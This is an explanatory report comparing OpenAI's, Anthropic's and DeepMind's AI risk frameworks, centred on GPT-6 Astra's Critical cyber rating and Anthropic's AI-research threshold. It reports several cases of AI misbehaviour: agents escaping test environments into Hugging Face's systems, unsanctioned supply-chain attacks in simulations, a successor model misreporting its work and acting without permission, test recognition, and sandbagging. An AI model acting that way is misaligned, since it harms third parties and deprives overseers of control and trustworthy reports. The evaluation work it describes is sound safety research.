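| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment |
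| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Can fully automate AI research |

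A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 the company had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had.

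OpenAI rates a model separately in each category, so weakness in other subjects doesn't lower its rating for hacking, whereas it can lower an overall level of general intelligence. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

### What the 2025 revision removed

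The first version also had Low and Medium levels. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concedes that they had little practical effect, because every decent model was at least Medium and everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. But he thinks they helped people compare models. Without them, the ratings don't distinguish a harmless model from one just short of High.

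The revision also dropped persuasion as a category. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because the old Critical threshold described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI also moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics without High or Critical thresholds.

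The meaning of a rating also changed. In 2023 OpenAI scored models before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. The new thresholds are based only on a model's ability, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar design. Its *critical capability levels* are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions, and DeepMind tests for early signs of them to have time to prepare. The September 2025 version covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, as well as models that might undermine human control. DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. DeepMind calls all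 of these levels "critical", whereas OpenAI uses the word only for its upper threshold, so a model could reach a critical level at DeepMind with abilities that OpenAI would rate High.

### How Astra became the first Critical model

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 박정환 (2026) describes the incident in *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델*. GPT-6 Astra, then in development, was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened security.

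On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra. This was a *precautionary classification*, which means treating a system as past a threshold because tests cannot rule that out. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

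By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to stop saying that it "cannot rule out" that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were strong enough for release. The company had held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and had restarted one of them on 28 August.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users of the public version could have it review code for security flaws but not write attacks. OpenAI planned to give trusted security professionals fuller access through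 a programme called Daybreak.

### The tests behind the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because the model had learned about old flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

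OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. These results matter more than the benchmark scores because they are closer to what the Critical threshold describes. But the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems without saying how many, so the rating still depended on judgment.

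Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on a set of simulated attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once.

The High rating for biology was more precautionary. Astra passed OpenAI's marker for High on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, but it passed one of them only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On that test, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and declined many of the others. Counting the refusals raised its score to 90%, above the 80% mark set by experts. This method avoids underrating a model that refuses dangerous questions, but it may overstate the model's knowledge.

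### The UK test

Three months after Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results directly relevant to the cyber rating. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers considered likely threats, had its security design reviewed and did not deliberately include a way in.

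GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI also rates Critical, broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, never succeeded. The gap between the two Critical models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

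The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that their cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run cost about $50 in computing and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, during which a real security team might have noticed the intrusion. The result therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

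The AI Security Institute's test is still rare outside evidence that a danger rating tracked danger. OpenAI assigned the ratings, and the institute, a government body, then tested the models on a network it had designed. Both Critical models succeeded and the High model failed, as we would expect if the ratings track danger. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models broke into a more secure network without human help, by routes the institute had not planted, which is close to what the Critical threshold describes. But the institute compared only three models, all from one company, and because the safeguards were off, it measured dangerous capability rather than overall risk.

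The institute's results also show how quickly this ability has grown. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026. After the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

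### GPT-6.1 Astra and propensity

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the reasons. The new model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

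These problems concern how a model tends to behave, so the danger ratings could not have revealed them. An honest model and a deceptive one with the same hacking skill would both be rated Critical. OpenAI released a model with its top danger rating and, 25 days later, shelved that model's successor because of the successor's behavior.

OpenAI considers propensity as well as the rating when it makes decisions. Under the framework, a model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 revision, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards.

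The two models that OpenAI did release show how far ability and behaviour can diverge:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| Broke into the UK's hardest test network | Never | In every completed run |
| Refused harmful cyber requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked a forbidden target during a very hard OpenAI hacking test | 55.4% of runs | Never |
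| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Unauthorised attacks in UK simulations | Less often | More often |

On most of these measures, the model with the higher danger rating behaved better. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it more reliably does what people intend.

The last row points the other way. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) gave models difficult security tests that seemed to give them internet access by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the test, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models simulated everything, so no real project was harmed.

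According to the system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher rate from the institute's later study. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI and the institute tested different temptations. They show that a model's propensity depends heavily on the situation, which makes it hard to assign to a single level.

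### Models that recognise tests

A test of propensity is informative only if the model behaves as it would outside the test. Researchers check for *test recognition* by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the share was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but it had only three days to test the model and concluded that its results were not strong evidence about Astra's alignment.

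In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The suspicions Astra wrote down therefore don't seem to fully explain its better behaviour, though a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

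A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In the UK simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes noticed actual mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, it may be less dangerous than the results suggest. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits.

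The bigger worry for ratings of ability is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when told to, and that the company would probably not reliably catch it. Sandbagging can only lower a rating. A model that has broken into a well-defended browser has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognized the test. Test recognition therefore casts more doubt on low ratings than on high ones, including Astra's rating for AI self-improvement.

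### OpenAI as its own judge

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests, assigned the ratings and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Under this kind of self-classification, a company that wanted to avoid delays could easily have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI chose the higher rating and delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which counts in its favour. The rating may also have had some commercial value, since security teams could take it as evidence that the model is very good at finding flaws.

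Some critics think the thresholds are too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the first version's structure but warned that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raised a milder concern about the 2025 thresholds, especially those for cybersecurity.

The Hugging Face incident gives these critics some support. The models that broke into a real company came before Astra, so OpenAI had rated none of them Critical. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and it believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the break-in.

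### Releasing a Critical model

A "Critical" cyber rating describes what a model can do without safeguards. The remaining risk also depends on what safeguards the company applies and who has access, so the release of a model with this rating doesn't necessarily mean that the public can use its full cyber ability.

OpenAI tried to stop criminals from using Astra for attacks and to stop Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added software that detects them, and applied stricter limits to users it considered risky. Another system monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these checks may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

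OpenAI argues that these measures sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and that defenders should be able to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also cites the evidence that Astra is harder to manipulate and better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The refusal figures give a rough idea of how much this helps. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of harmful cyber requests and Astra failed to refuse 8.5%, about a fifth as many. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts would be:

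- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.59^10 ≈ 99%
- GPT-6 Astra: 1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Against a persistent attacker, Astra's advantage shrinks from nearly fivefold to less than twofold, and the help it gives is more useful. The attacker's real chance of success should be lower, because OpenAI has other safeguards and can ban accounts. The calculation also leaves out how often people would try. A Critical model with strong safeguards could therefore pose more or less risk than a High model with weaker ones, and the ratings don't show which.

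In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) doubted in August whether OpenAI could contain such a model. The company's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and a more capable model would make another escape more serious. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, but it admits that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

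It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards. In August it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, and it restarted a large training run four days before announcing the rating. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were the safeguards it had promised to specify. But the release came less than four weeks after its first public warning, which left outsiders little time to judge whether the standard was high enough.

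Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have released Astra only after scoring it Medium or below with its safeguards in place. OpenAI would have assigned that score too, but the public would have learned from it how much danger the company thought remained.

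## Anthropic's safety levels and the threshold for AI-driven research

OpenAI's danger ratings describe what a model can do. Anthropic's original levels described both how dangerous a model was and how carefully the company had to handle it. Anthropic published these *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs, in September 2023 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the policy the first of its kind and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

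### One name for the danger and the safeguards

Anthropic modelled its levels on biosafety levels, the sets of precautions that laboratories use when handling germs. Researchers study Ebola at level 4, in sealed laboratories, and harmless bacteria at level 1, on an open bench.

The 2023 policy used the same number for a model and for the security and release rules that applied to it. ASL-1 covered systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as chess programs, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. "An ASL-3 model" could therefore mean a dangerous model or a well-guarded one, so the label might alarm some readers and reassure others.

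Anthropic separated the two meanings in October 2024. It kept "ASL" for the safeguards and described the danger with capability thresholds, which had their own names. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) paired them as follows, with "CBRN" standing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Capability threshold | What a model could do | Safeguards required |
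|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 rules on both misuse and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources | ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
| AI R&D-4 | Do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
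| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

A model that reached the AI R&D-4 threshold needed level 3 security, so the threshold number no longer matched the security level. In the same update, Anthropic dropped a plan to define tests for each new level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to one threshold and far from another, and a single number would not show this.

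### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed CBRN-3, as it had done for every earlier model, but it had not established that the model had passed. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The classification was therefore precautionary, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 15 months later. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

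The rule accepted the expense of over-classifying some models to avoid under-classifying others, which is sensible when under-classification could kill many people. Opus 4's "ASL-3" label was therefore not a finding that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

The new safeguards included *classifiers*, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with these weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security rules so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but the change shows that a company that assigns its own levels can also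 change what a level requires.

Safeguards can also fail while the label stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

### What version 3.0 changed

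Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that the company would pause if it lacked those measures. Version 3.0 dropped the promise and stopped setting out safeguards for future ASLs, although Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for protections already in place.

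The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model into the second category, which it does not promise to follow alone. In return, the company committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which are public but not binding.

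Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives as the main reason for the change that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Williams and Freund report a second reason. The old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a high threshold, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

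The second reason applies to any scale on which companies classify their own systems. Lightening a level's requirements gives a company less motive to keep its systems classified below that level, but it also means the company has to do less when a system reaches it.

Critics focused on the loss of the promise to pause. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls it the only commitment in the original policy that really bound the company. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. They thought a report that admits high risk but defends the release would attract less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

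But the old promise was weaker than it looked, because since 2024 a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people think the promise was firm. They still conclude that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow, and they value the risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but the August one proved him wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot of alarming information it could have withheld.

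Anthropic's rewritten policy has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It has none for hacking, for which OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. Version 2.1 listed hacking as an ability to investigate, but version 3.0 removed it without explanation. The missing threshold therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic's models are worse at hacking than OpenAI's.

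### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic treats automated research as an early warning because, although it is not directly harmful, it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave less time to prepare safeguards.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later, while Anthropic was still struggling to show that its models were below AI R&D-4, Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a single research threshold, close to the old, higher AI R&D-5.

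In February the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

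1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that AI capabilities overall will improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to, say, more staff or more computing power.
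3. The trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress if it continues.

The July version also made clear that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI help restored it to normal, progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but it would not be accelerating. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

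### Why twice the productivity is not twice the progress

A company could double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of the threshold. Anthropic's own example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these improve AI as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means getting an 81-fold gain in a single year. The speed of progress, relative to normal, is:

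speed = ln(gain in one year) / ln(9)

The table applies this formula to invented cases. Computing power triples in all of them, because better researchers do not speed up chip factories.

| Case | Gain from algorithms | Total gain in a year | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| Productivity doubles, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Productivity doubles, algorithms improve twice as fast | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
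| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

Even if doubling productivity doubled progress in algorithms, the company would be only halfway from the normal speed to the threshold. The actual speedup might be smaller, because researchers have to wait for computing power to run some experiments, and the easiest discoveries come first.

Faster coding does not automatically double productivity. If researchers spend half their time on code and AI makes that half instantaneous, they can at most double their output, because the other half takes as long as before. People raised this limit when discussing a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about how much AI was helping Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's reports that Claude writes most of its code are therefore weak evidence that the threshold has been met.

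### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, when the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | AI had sped up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | First share prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a major acceleration until after it had happened |
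| 2 November | Amended prospectus | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Models from July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected progress |

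In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but did not think the report had shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

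By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is reported that the company was less sure of this than before because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

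In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, even though those models might have crossed the threshold. The two judgments are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which should come before the danger. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

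METR published a broader study the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main measurement at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

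People at METR drew different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works there and had read the study and Anthropic's policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### How the filing and the system card can both be right

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 10 November, one day after the system card for Mythos 5.2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the two. Anthropic judged one model in the card and the company's rate of progress in the filing, where it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

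For example, suppose Anthropic measures progress at 1.9 times the baseline and forecasts 2.3 times for its next models. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so Anthropic can meet the threshold even though no existing model does. The other way to meet the threshold depends on a single model, but according to the card, Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

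The two documents are consistent, but they could easily confuse someone who read only one. An investor who saw the filing might think Anthropic was already selling a model past the threshold, while a customer who saw the card might think the company was still below it.

### A sharp line through an uncertain measurement

The threshold is exactly 2 times the normal speed, but progress doesn't change abruptly at that point. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in Anthropic's example, a year at 1.97 times the normal speed brings a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. METR's confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, corresponds to gains of 27-fold to about 470-fold. The uncertainty is so much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2 that nobody could have used these figures to tell whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold.

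The measurement also lags behind changes in the speed of progress. Suppose progress doubles in speed on 1 January and a company measures it over the previous 12 months. After six months, the measured speed is only 1.5 times the old one, and it takes a full year to reach 2. In practice the delay is longer, because researchers have to finish a model before they can test it. METR's main measurement shows faster growth since October 2025, and Anthropic announced 13 months later that it had met the threshold. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the early part of this acceleration, so the threshold may not have been met for the whole period.

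Better tests may not come soon. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

Anthropic had to rely on its own judgment because neither the threshold's definition nor the measurement was enough to settle whether the threshold had been passed. Under the 2025 policy, the company would have had to act as though a model had passed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. Under the current policy, the research threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. In August the company privately thought it plausible that it had passed a factor of 2, which might have been enough to meet the older policy's standard.

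Anthropic also had a commercial interest in whether the threshold had been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the first prospectus as making AI-driven research the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Crossing the threshold would therefore be both a danger and a commercial success. Anthropic could have been tempted to declare it crossed early to impress investors, or late to avoid safety duties and alarm. No public evidence shows that either motive determined its decision.

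The best argument for counting expected progress is that a company that waits for the measurements may prepare its safeguards a year too late. A false alarm would do little harm if the safeguards were worth having anyway. Zinner makes the point about delay but also notes that outsiders cannot check a forecast they cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is a fair concern if faster AI research is itself the danger.

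### What followed from the determination

Little happened in the short term. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take at the threshold, including ambitious security research, tests of its models' behaviour, and a record of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for threats. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers. The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

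It is less clear whether the determination triggers the policy's stricter rules. An outside expert must review a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming a model, so this rule may not apply yet. Refusing an outside review would still be awkward for Anthropic, because its planned measures include one.

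Another rule would require Anthropic to delay development if it had or was about to have such a model, could not make a strong case that the model was safe, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. Anthropic is unlikely to have that evidence because OpenAI is so close behind or ahead.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause was voluntary; Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. Its policy does not require such a pause at the research threshold, so the determination may not have been the cause.

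### Laws that rely on companies' own frameworks

Frameworks like Anthropic's began as voluntary promises, but Williams and Freund call them a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Under the two state laws, large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and follow it, but these developers write the framework themselves, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

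This gives the promises legal force. In California, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and if it changes the framework significantly, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a company that sets a very high threshold and stays below it has complied. A company with a strict framework would also be easier to punish than a competitor with a vague one.

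The law also does not necessarily enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that the public knows. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Breaking a promise in the policy is therefore not automatically a breach of SB 53.

Lawmakers had a good reason to leave the details to companies, which know more about their models and can correct a rule faster than a legislature. Anthropic published its research threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July. If California had copied the February wording into law, its courts might have had to decide whether "two years of progress" meant twice the progress or twice the productivity.

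## What studies show about labels and risk judgment

The fear that AI levels mislead people combines three claims:

- People misread the scale.
- The label changes how dangerous they think something is, even when the facts stay the same.
- Their changed judgment affects what they do, or what governments do.

There is good evidence that people misread these labels. For example, drivers misunderstand their duties under the levels of driving automation, and employees struggled to classify their own projects under the EU AI Act. The evidence that labels change people's judgments of risk is more mixed, and some of the best of it concerns hazards other than AI. There is very little evidence that these changed judgments affect what people do.

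### Hurricane categories

The Saffir-Simpson scale, which American forecasters have used for decades, rates hurricanes from 1 to 5 by wind speed, but water kills far more people. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49% of deaths in US hurricanes to storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, 27% to rain and 8% to wind. Hurricane Katrina was only a Category 3 storm in 2005, but its floods helped kill more than 1,800 people. Most people wrongly assume that potential damage rises in equal steps from one category to the next.

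The researchers compared this scale with a newer one that rates wind, surge and rain separately and then combines them. The overall category is never lower than the highest of the three ratings, and it can reach 6 when several hazards are extreme. In autumn 2024, 4,000 residents of US coastal states each read warnings about ten invented storms. The warnings gave the same wind speed, surge height and rainfall under either scale. Four of the storms show how far the scales can differ:

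| Invented storm | Wind (rating) | Surge (rating) | Rain (rating) | Category on the wind scale | Category on the new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nu | 85 mph (1) | 10 feet (4) | 31 inches (5) | 1 | 5 |
| Phi | 120 mph (3) | 20 feet (5) | 12 inches (2) | 3 | 5 |
| Theta | 145 mph (4) | 20 feet (5) | 31 inches (5) | 4 | 6 |
| Tau | 120 mph (3) | 8 feet (2) | 8 inches (1) | 3 | 3 |

The new scale raised the average intention to evacuate from 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 for four storms, including Nu, Phi and Theta, that were at least two categories higher on it than on the old scale. It lowered the average from 3.1 to 2.7 for two storms, including Tau, that had the same category on both scales.

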